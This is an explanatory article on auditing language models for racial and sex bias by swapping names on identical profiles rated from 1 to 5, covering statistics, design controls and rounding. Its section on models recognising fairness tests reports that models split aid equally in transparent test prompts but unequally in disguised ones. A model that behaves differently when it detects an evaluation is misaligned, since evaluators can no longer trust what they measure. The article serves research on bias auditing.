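# Judging small differences in language model ratings between demographic names on a five-point scale

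## What a name audit on a five-point scale measures

A name audit tests for bias in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An auditor gives the model identical material, such as a job application, a loan file or a patient's notes, under names associated with different groups, and compares the answers. The material that stays the same while the name changes is called the profile. If the model rates a profile higher when the applicant is Emily Walsh than when she is Lakisha Washington, the auditor has reason to suspect that the name caused the difference.

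Many audits ask the model to rate each profile with a whole number from 1 to 5. The average ratings for two groups then often differ by a few hundredths of a point, far less than the one-point minimum by which a single rating can change. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rate hiring profiles and found that Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on average than White-associated ones. A difference this small could reflect a real preference or chance variation in the sample, and even a real preference might be too small to change anything.

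### From employers to language models

The method comes from labour economics. Employers see more of an applicant than any survey records, so when Black workers fared worse than White workers with similar survey data, the cause could always be something that only the employer saw. Some researchers instead sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but training could not make two people identical, and the actors knew what the study was for.

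The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used résumés instead of actors in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each randomly assigned a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, résumé quality was the same on average in both groups, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points had to come from the names.

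About 88% of the advertisements produced equal treatment, usually because nobody got a call, so they contributed nothing to that gap. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American names in 3.5%, and the gap comes from the difference between those two shares. Gaps in language model ratings often arise the same way, from an imbalance within the small share of cases where the ratings differ.

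Audits use names because résumés seldom state a person's race, and a name can suggest it without adding a qualification. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered other signals, such as membership of a minority organisation, but rejected them because they might convey more than race. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. They excluded Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many people did not associate them with African-Americans.

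A name is still an imperfect stand-in for race, because some readers don't recognize the race it is meant to suggest, and it may also hint at social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for a class effect by comparing callbacks with the average education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used a different set of names, concede that their design cannot separate race from such connotations.

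Later experiments applied the same logic on a larger scale. The human benchmark in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a 2022 study by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

The same experiment can be run on a language model with little change beyond putting the model in the employer's place. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, changing the name, title and pronouns to match. The models had to summarise each candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely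 hire"). Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models separately to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without such a check, a rating gap of zero might only mean that the model failed to detect the applicant's race or sex.

Other audits use a simpler prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran ask the model to rate an application's priority from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) and return only the integer. Rating priority is slightly different from rating whether to hire someone, so a 4 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 4 on the other.

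An auditor cannot assume which group a gap will favour. Gaebler and colleagues found moderately higher ratings for women and for minority applicants. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked models for advice about named people, such as what to offer for a used bicycle or as a starting salary, and names associated with Black women got the worst outcomes. Gao and colleagues, who asked 14 models for a yes or no on each applicant, found that the direction changed over time. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-associated names by 2.12 percentage points, while each later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-associated names. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a name audit of medical advice, lists other conflicting findings, including a preference for White over Hispanic applicants in hiring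 emails, which shifted with the wording of the prompt.

### How to calculate a mean gap

Suppose an auditor has 100 job applications and asks a model to rate each one twice, once under a White-associated name and once under a Black-associated name. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. Here are ten of the profiles:

| Profile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
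| White-associated name | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Black-associated name | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 |

The mean gap is the average rating under one group's names minus the average under the other's. For these ten profiles it is 3.5 − 3.4 = +0.1, where a plus sign means the Black-associated names were rated higher. A paired comparison, which subtracts the ratings profile by profile and averages the differences, gives the same answer and also shows where the gap comes from. Seven of the ten profiles got the same rating under both sets of names, two were rated higher under the Black-associated names, and one was rated lower.

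Over all 100 profiles, the mean ratings are 3.40 and 3.45, a gap of +0.05. The model can only answer in whole numbers, so this gap comes from whole-point changes in some of the profiles. Under the Black-associated name, 10 profiles gained a point, 5 lost one and 85 kept the same rating, for a net gain of 5 points across 100 profiles.

Four statistical terms describe how seriously to take that number.

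The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Suppose the ratings under White-associated names are 5 ones, 15 twos, 30 threes, 35 fours and 15 fives. Their standard deviation is about 1.07, so a typical rating is roughly a point away from the mean of 3.40. The paired differences have a much smaller standard deviation, about 0.39, because most of them are zero.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle on with unlimited data. For a paired comparison it equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of profiles:

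$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.39}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.039$$

The mean gap of 0.05 is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors away from zero.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.03 to +0.13. The "95%" describes the method, meaning that if many auditors ran the same kind of study and built their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval contains zero, as well as gaps more than twice as large as the one the auditor saw.

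The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. In the example it is about 0.20. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback gap had a p-value below 0.0001.

Two audits can report nearly the same gap but deserve different readings. Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap of 0.047, close to the invented 0.05, but their standard error was 0.023 and their interval runs from +0.002 to +0.092. The interval barely excludes zero, and the result did not meet the stricter standard they applied because they were testing 36 contrasts at once.

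### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, both described in the US Supreme Court's 2009 opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and someone who sues over it must show a discriminatory intent or motive. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool disadvantages a group, whatever the intent. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it relates to the job and meets a business necessity, but may still lose if it refused an available alternative that does less harm.

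The Civil Rights Act of 1964 originally made employers liable only for disparate treatment. The Supreme Court added disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required a high school diploma that it could not show was related to the work. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion calling the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, but according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private and state-law claims.

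A name swap tests for disparate treatment more directly than for disparate impact, because it shows whether the same application would have fared better under another name. Disparate impact concerns the results for a real pool of applicants, whose schools, jobs and writing styles differ between groups, and a name audit removes those differences by design. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. A name audit would find no gap in its ratings, but the system could still rate one group lower because of other details. When they hid names and pronouns in their real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed.

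Salinas and colleagues instead argue that an audit of this kind identifies the effect of names, which only correlate with race, so a gap points to disparate impact rather than disparate treatment. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. They are right that a gap does not prove a legal violation, because a model may be reacting to the social class a name suggests, and a difference in ratings does not establish a motive. Still, the audit measures a difference in treatment between two applications that are identical except for the name, and it provides almost no information about how real groups would fare.

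The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) has terms that fit better. It distinguishes differential treatment on the basis of race from differential effect, where inadequately justified factors other than race disadvantage a racial group. It defines both more broadly than their legal counterparts. A name audit tests for differential treatment to the extent that the name signals race and little else.

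### Cause, noise and size

The mean gap of 0.05 raises three questions: whether the names caused it, whether it is more than noise, and whether it is large enough to matter. People tend to confuse these questions, and easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to all three.

A gap between name groups can be much larger than noise would explain and still have nothing to do with the names. In a side experiment on the wording of their prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran found averages of 3.01 for Black-associated names and 3.43 for White-associated ones, a gap many times larger than their main result. A scheduling error had caused it by giving the two groups different applications. When they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. Collecting more data with the error in place would have measured the gap more precisely without revealing anything more about race.

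A sound design doesn't remove noise either. In the invented audit, the two versions of each application differ only in the name, so nothing else differs systematically between the groups. But a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and another 100 applications might have split 7 to 8 instead of 10 to 5. A large gap can also be noise. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the materials of an earlier audit of charitable aid, they got a gap of +0.193 points, four times their hiring figure, but the interval ran from −0.133 to +0.544, which includes zero.

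A large enough study can detect almost any difference, however small. Gao and colleagues compared 24,024 pairs of applicants for each model and found that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, favoured Black-associated names by 0.70 percentage points, or seven callbacks per thousand applicants. The difference was significant at the 1% level, which makes it hard to attribute to chance, but whether it is tolerable depends on how much the callbacks matter and how many people the system screens. Bertrand and Mullainathan judged the size of the gap they found by comparing it with the effect of experience. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White name helped an applicant about as much as eight more years of work.

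A result that is not significant needs the same caution, because it does not show that the model treats both groups alike. The invented audit has a p-value of 0.20, but its interval reaches +0.13, so it does not rule out a true gap of a tenth of a point, which could matter to an auditor.

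## Designing the comparison so that a gap can only come from the names

A mean gap measures the effect of the names only if nothing else differs between the two sets of ratings. Researchers who study employers assign names to résumés at random, because an employer would notice the same résumé under eight names. A language model has no memory of earlier separate requests, so an auditor can have it rate the same profile under every name, which statisticians call full crossing.

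### Every profile under every name

In their main experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran wrote prompts for three fields: hiring, lending and emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently patients need care. For each field they took 12 profiles and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, which makes 480 prompts per field. Each group's average covers the same 12 profiles, so a strong profile raises every group's average by the same amount and doesn't affect the gap between groups.

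An audit can use fewer names per profile and keep this balance. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application and gave each version a name drawn at random from the 20 they had chosen for its demographic group. They also removed other details that could reveal race or sex, such as mentions of a husband or wife, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities picked at random.

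The balance is easy to break by accident, as the scheduling error in Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiment shows. They tested two paraphrases of the instruction on only a quarter of the 480 hiring prompts. The fixed schedule that matched names to applications kept giving each application the same few names.

Suppose an auditor makes the same mistake with a list of eight names that alternates between White-associated and Black-associated names. The auditor assigns them in turn to four applications, so that each application gets two names. Application 1 gets names 1 and 5, which are both White-associated, and application 2 gets names 2 and 6, which are both Black-associated. Each application gets names from only one group, so if applications 1 and 3 are stronger than the others, the White-associated names will appear to raise ratings.

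In the real experiment, the first paraphrase seemed to turn a slight advantage for Black-associated names into a large penalty:

| | Black-associated names | White-associated names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating under the paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |
| Average baseline rating of the applications that each group received | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |

The second row accounts for the whole gap, because the Black-associated names were attached to weaker applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's regression first estimated the penalty at −0.32 points (95% interval −0.42 to −0.22). When they compared both groups on the same applications, the estimate shrank to −0.01 (−0.07 to +0.06), which is the change in the gap that came with the new wording. A fresh run, in which every application got an equal share of each group's names, gave +0.01.

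The second paraphrase used the same faulty schedule and produced almost the same averages, 3.05 and 3.48, but this time the regression gave a contrast of +0.01. When most applications carry only some groups' names, a regression has little information for separating the effect of the name from the quality of the application, so its estimate can vary widely. Auditors do better to prevent the problem. Before looking at any gap, they can count how often each profile appears under each group's names and check that the profiles each group received have the same average baseline rating.

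### Which names to use

Full crossing cannot separate a group from a single name. If Emily stands for all White women and Lakisha for all Black women, anything peculiar to the name Lakisha will look like an effect of race, a problem that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* raises about earlier audits. The remedy is to average over several names. Suppose that names within a group typically differ by *s* rating points for reasons unrelated to the group. With *k* names per group, these quirks add a typical error to the mean gap of

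$$s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If *s* is 0.1, using one name per group gives an error of 0.14 points, nearly three times the gap of 0.05 in the invented audit of 100 profiles. Using ten names per group reduces the error to about 0.045. Adding more profiles doesn't reduce it, because the same name quirks affect every profile.

Vohra and Ravikiran found little sign that individual names skewed their results. They estimated that names within a group differed by only 0.004 standard deviations, and leaving out any one of the 40 names changed no main estimate by more than 0.02. This is reassuring, but a change of 0.02 is not negligible compared with a gap of 0.047.

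The names must also suggest the intended group to a reader, and being distinctive in public records doesn't guarantee that a name will. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, had about 4,000 US residents judge 600 names that were common and racially distinctive in official data. Respondents recognised the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for names from other groups.

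In the same survey, respondents thought that people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. If a model rates such names lower, the cause could be race, class or presumed nationality.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested the 30 names in *AgentFairBench*, the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, on ten volunteers. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black-associated names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, and never did so for a White-associated name. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic-associated names, they assumed the person was born abroad, so the researchers stopped interpreting any result for those names as an effect of race. Ten volunteers recruited by the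 researchers are a weak sample, but their ratings point in the same direction as the results of the much larger survey.

When Morla and colleagues asked four language models the same questions, one model rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower status, and another rated none of them that way. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a set of names carries the same mix of race and class for every model.

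One partial solution is to match the names on the unwanted signals. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), an audit of how models respond to requests for charitable aid, started from 533 full names that people had rated in an earlier study. Lukk kept the names that most raters assigned clearly to one race, then chose the five in each group closest to the average for perceived competence and hard work. The average perceived competence of the four racial groups ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names. Matching on competence makes class a less likely explanation for a gap, but it does not remove differences in presumed nationality. The Asian-associated names, for example, still include Tuan Nguyen and Gurdeep Singh.

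Unlike human readers, language models split text into chunks called tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rarer one takes several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) connects both this difference in length and the demographic associations of names with unequal treatment by models. Rare names and minority names overlap, so a gap in ratings may partly reflect how the model splits the names.

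Some auditors strengthen the signal by adding other details to the name, but then they cannot tell which detail caused a gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. When told to base the estimate on the entire profile, all five models gave the male version a higher average, by 1% to 3%, whether they were acting as a regular recruiter or as a senior HR expert. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives, a gap remained in only four of eight cases, at roughly a third to three fifths of its former size. An auditor measuring the effect of a name should therefore use the same adjectives in both versions.

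### What the model reads from a name

The model must also recognise the group each name is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking their models directly. In a similar check by Morla and colleagues, their four models identified the intended race of all 30 names when given only the names.

Other checks have had much worse results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models a short note with the user's first name, followed by an ordinary request for advice. They then asked the models whether the user was "Black", "White" or "unknown". GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99% of the time when the note stated that the user was Black, but only 9% to 36% of the time when the note gave just a Black-associated first name, depending on the list of names.

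The measured gap can shrink when a model doesn't associate some of the names with the intended group. If a model rates applicants 0.15 points higher when it infers that they are Black, but infers this from only 30% of the Black-associated names, the measured gap will be 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 points. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not measure how well their models recognised the names, so they cannot exclude this explanation for their small gaps.

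The check is limited because a model may answer "unknown" out of caution, and its answer to a direct question may not match what affects its ratings. In Keita and colleagues' check, four models recognised Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab applicants almost every time but identified only 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A White-associated name may act as a neutral default, in which case the audit compares names that signal a group with names that do not.

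Names are also only one way to signal race. Tonneau and colleagues compared them with explicit labels, past conversations with real users, and requests rewritten in African American Vernacular English. They tested three kinds of advice on three models, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race fared better. For race, the result from a single cue contradicted the result from the majority of cues in 32% of cases.

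Part of that disagreement comes from the cues themselves. Rewriting a request in dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Names were more consistent, as three lists with hardly any names in common shifted the models' answers in almost identical ways (a correlation of about 0.99) and usually showed little difference between races. An audit that uses well-chosen names is therefore likely to be repeatable, but its result may not hold for an applicant whose race shows in other ways.

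*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from six cues and reports that highly explicit cues produce stronger bias than implicit ones. However, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found no difference between groups that remained significant after statistical correction, whether it stated patients' race and sex outright or gave only a name.

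### Three audits with ratings from 1 to 5

Three audits show what this method finds when auditors apply it with care. The figures are Black minus White, in rating points:

| Audit | What the models rated | Models | Mean gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Teaching applications | 8 | Positive for most models | Varies by model |
| Lukk | Requests for charitable aid | 14 | +0.09 | +0.05 to +0.14 |
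| Vohra and Ravikiran | Job applications | 5 | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Loan applications | 5 | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Emergency patients | 5 | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 |

Gaebler and colleagues found a moderate advantage for women and minority applicants, but in models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers tested the result on GPT-3.5 by rewording the prompt four times through translation into another language and back, leaving out the interview transcripts, moving the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. The pattern held after each change.

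Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and made eight versions of each, with a name from a different group on each version, for a total of 600 requests. The 14 models rated the funding priority of each request separately. Besides the gap for Black claimants, Lukk found advantages of 0.06 points for Hispanic claimants (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.05 for Asian claimants (0.005 to 0.09). Men and women received similar ratings.

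Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their estimates for hiring and lending are about half the size of Lukk's, and none of their results stayed statistically significant after they corrected for 36 comparisons. Four of the five models leaned towards Black-associated names in hiring. In a small, exploratory rerun of the hiring task with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the combined gap for two of the models dropped from +0.075 to +0.009, so a setting unrelated to race may change the gap.

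Most of these gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent. Vohra and Ravikiran borrowed Lukk's names and much of the wording of Lukk's prompt, so a quirk of either could affect both audits. Gaebler and colleagues used different names and real applications, so their agreement is more informative, though the models they tested were several generations older.

### Planted disparities and other controls

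An audit that finds no gap might have missed one. To test for this, an auditor can plant a disparity of known size in the data and check whether the analysis detects it. In the invented audit of 100 profiles, the auditor could raise five randomly chosen ratings under Black-associated names by one point each. The measured gap should then grow by 0.05 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage data:

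| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The recovered sizes follow the planted ones, and the analysis clearly detects the two largest disparities. It cannot distinguish the two smallest from zero, and these are about the size of the disputed differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted the disparities in a task where the models ranked patients, so the test doesn't show what their analysis of ratings can detect. A planted disparity tests only the statistics, so an audit could pass even if the models never connected its names with race.

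A placebo comparison checks for the opposite error, finding a gap where none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran gave some sets of applicants names from a single racial group and sex, then divided them into made-up groups. Any consistent difference between those groups would be a false alarm. An auditor who collects ratings can do the same by randomly splitting the White-associated names into two halves and calculating the gap between their ratings.

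They also replaced the difference in race with an irrelevant one, such as a hobby or a neighbourhood. If a difference in hobby changes a model's output as much as a difference in race does, the change seen with race may have little to do with race.

List position matters whenever a prompt contains several applicants. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking task, the first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places (0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, that is about twice the largest demographic difference in the same task, although the data are too noisy to establish that position matters more. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also reports significant position bias when models choose between two résumés or among four, but no overall difference in scores associated with Indian names. Auditors deal with position bias by rotating the applicants so that every group appears equally often in each position.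 Asking for a rating of only one applicant per prompt avoids the problem.

### When a model recognises a fairness test

A model that receives the same application under four names can easily infer what the auditor is testing, and it may then give equal answers that it would not give in ordinary use. Lukk tested this by asking models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. Transparent prompts repeated a single appeal under different names. Disguised prompts each combined different appeals, and Lukk rotated the names among the appeals across many prompts. The auditor could still calculate the effect of a name, but no single prompt looked like a test.

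The median model split the money equally in all of the transparent prompts, but in only 2% of the disguised ones when race varied and 28% when sex varied. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise an audit and give the socially desirable answer. They may have learned from training data to respond this way to prompts that resemble bias tests, without inferring the purpose. Or they may split equally because that is the right thing to do when two requests are identical. Models split equally in only 3% of cases when otherwise identical appeals gave different reasons for needing money, which Lukk cites as evidence that the behaviour is specific to race and sex.

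The reason for needing money is a weaker comparison than a hobby, because it could plausibly justify giving someone more or less money. The hobby comparison gave a different result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, the models gave all four applicants equal ranks in 100% of the prompts that varied only race and 100% of those that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood. They never ranked all four equally in the disguised prompts.

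Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment cannot separate the effect of identical applications from the effect of a recognisable test, because the two always occurred together. They showed each model its earlier prompt in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the race prompts as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of the hobby prompts.

The models' answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When they had to choose from a list of purposes, they picked the fairness test for 70% of the disguised prompts, but also for 74% of the placebo prompts, which contained no difference in race. Without a list, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised prompts, so the models got the idea from the list.

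Ratings of single applicants seem less exposed to this problem, since the model has no other applicant to compare with. When the models described the single-applicant prompts in their own words, they never called them fairness tests. When they were given the list, however, the share of these prompts they called fairness tests ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Studies other than name audits give mixed evidence on whether models answer differently when they recognise a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts worded more like a gender bias test led six models to choose "they" more often and "he" less often. They describe this as a response to the wording, which could occur without any awareness of a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of bias that stems from a model's own values, reports that a note announcing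 an evaluation greatly reduced the bias, though most models showed few signs of awareness without the note. The literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which awareness changed behaviour, and another in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, barely changed its answers.

### Does the question format decide the direction?

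Lukk argues that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement among audits. When the same 14 models ranked aid requests side by side, Asian claimants, who had an advantage in the ratings, ranked 0.067 places below White claimants (interval 0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 places below White claimants, though the interval just includes zero. Black claimants, who had gained most in the ratings, showed no difference from White claimants.

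Format can't be the whole explanation. Lukk's table of earlier audits lists six that showed models one applicant at a time and asked for a rating or a decision. Two found an advantage for women and minorities, and four found a penalty. Those audits used different models, names and tasks, any of which could explain the split.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. Their main test compared Black-associated and White-associated names in hiring, and the difference between the rating gap and the ranking gap was +0.01 standard deviations (−0.15 to +0.17). That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. They then collected many more rankings, and an equivalence test ruled out a penalty of 0.067 places for Black-associated names in hiring.

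This is good evidence about Black applicants, but Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Asian and, less clearly, Hispanic claimants were the ones ranked lower. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested those groups and found no reversal in any field, but their intervals were about half a standard deviation wide or more, so their results don't rule out a small reversal for the groups in which Lukk reported one.

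When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models, the gaps in both ratings and rankings went in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was clearly different from zero. They conjecture that something about charitable appeals produces the reversal.

The two ranking tasks also handled ties differently. Vohra and Ravikiran told the models that equal ranks were acceptable, while Lukk required a strict order and treated ties as errors. Under Lukk's rule, a model with no real preference must still rank someone last, and a faint association with a name might decide who. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their result is therefore evidence only against a reversal in rankings that permit ties, and that forcing an order may have caused part of Lukk's result.

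When Lukk put the tied answers back into the analysis, the penalty for Asian claimants fell only from 0.067 to 0.065 places. But the models gave those ties against instructions, and they might tie far more often if allowed to. Vohra and Ravikiran left out a version without ties because a forced order among identical applications would mostly measure list position. That objection does not apply to disguised prompts, where the applications differ in quality, so a strict ranking of disguised job applications could still test Lukk's explanation.

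## What a few hundredths of a point mean on a five-point scale

The 0.05 gap in the invented audit comes from whole-point changes in a few of its 100 profiles. Turning the averages back into counts helps show what such a gap means on any five-point scale.

### Counting one-step moves

A rating of 4 equals 1 plus three steps: one for reaching 2, one for reaching 3 and one for reaching 4. Every whole-number rating from 1 to 5 breaks down this way. Averaged over a group, each step becomes the share of ratings that reach that level:

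$$\text{mean} = 1 + P(\ge 2) + P(\ge 3) + P(\ge 4) + P(\ge 5)$$

Here P(≥ 4), for example, is the share of ratings that are 4 or 5. The 1 at the start is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one mean from the other. The gap between the means is therefore the sum of the gaps in the four shares.

Suppose the Black-associated names in the invented audit received 5 ones, 14 twos, 28 threes, 37 fours and 16 fives, compared with 5, 15, 30, 35 and 15 for the White-associated names:

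| | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated names | 95% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 3.40 |
| Black-associated names | 95% | 81% | 53% | 16% | 3.45 |
| Gap | 0 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +0.05 |

The gaps in the shares add up to 5 percentage points, or 0.05. On any whole-number scale, a mean gap of 0.05 equals a net five one-point moves per 100 ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring gap of 0.047 is slightly smaller, and Lukk's gap of 0.09 equals a net nine moves per 100.

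The word "net" hides a lot. All of these patterns produce a gap of exactly 0.05 across 100 profiles:

| Ratings that rise | Ratings that fall | Unchanged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, by one point each | 0 | 95 | 0.022 |
| 10, by one point each | 5, by one point each | 85 | 0.039 |
| 15, by one point each | 10, by one point each | 75 | 0.050 |
| 1 by four points, 1 by one point | 0 | 98 | 0.041 |

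If five of 100 ratings rise by one point with the Black-associated name and none fall, the mean gap is 0.05 and the name never lowers a rating. If 15 rise by one point and 10 fall by one point, the gap is still 0.05, but the name lowers 10 ratings and the standard error is more than twice as large. If 25 rise and 25 fall, the gap is zero even though half the applicants got a different rating. A single applicant whose rating jumps from 1 to 5 would account for four fifths of a 0.05 gap, so the auditor should read the model's answer for that applicant before drawing any conclusion about a group.

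The effect of a small difference in the mean also depends on where on the scale the ratings change. Raising five ratings from 1 to 2 changes the mean as much as raising five from 3 to 4, but only the second change affects who is selected at a cut-off of 4.

### Steps and rounding in reported means

With *N* ratings in each group, changing one rating by one point changes that group's mean by 1/*N*. If a model rates 20 profiles once per group, the gap between two groups must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 0.02. A gap of 0.05 might come from a one-point difference on a single profile. Rating each profile under five names per group would give 100 ratings per group and steps of 0.01, but the audit would still cover only 20 profiles.

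Brown and Heathers (2016) used the same fact to look for errors in psychology papers. Their GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether a reported mean could equal a whole-number total divided by the sample size. For example, 28 whole-number ratings can average 3.43 (a total of 96) or 3.46 (a total of 97), but not 3.45. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test requires whole-number data and a known sample size. An audit could fail the test just because it counts refused requests as ratings. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test is useful mainly for small audits and subgroups.

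Rounding the means themselves can also distort the gap between them. At one decimal place, 3.649 becomes 3.6 and 3.651 becomes 3.7, so two nearly identical means appear to be 0.1 apart. But 3.551 and 3.649 both become 3.6, which hides a gap of 0.098. The invented means of 3.40 and 3.45 would usually appear as 3.4 and 3.5, which doubles the gap. Even when both means are rounded to two decimals, the difference between them can be off by up to 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 gap in this example. Auditors can avoid these errors by calculating the gap from the original ratings and rounding only the result.

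### Whole numbers as a rounded hidden score

A model limited to whole numbers might still lean towards one applicant by less than a point. A simple way to represent this is to treat each rating as a hidden score, such as 3.7, rounded to the nearest whole number. The rating changes only when the hidden score crosses 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5.

If the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average rating is

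$$1 + \sum_{c} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right), \qquad c = 1.5,\ 2.5,\ 3.5,\ 4.5$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Each term is one of the four shares from before. Now suppose that a different name raises every hidden score by 0.05. The gap that the auditor sees depends on where the scores are centred and how widely they vary:

| Standard deviation of hidden scores | Visible gap, centred on 4.0 | Visible gap, centred on 3.5 |
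|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.042 | 0.047 |

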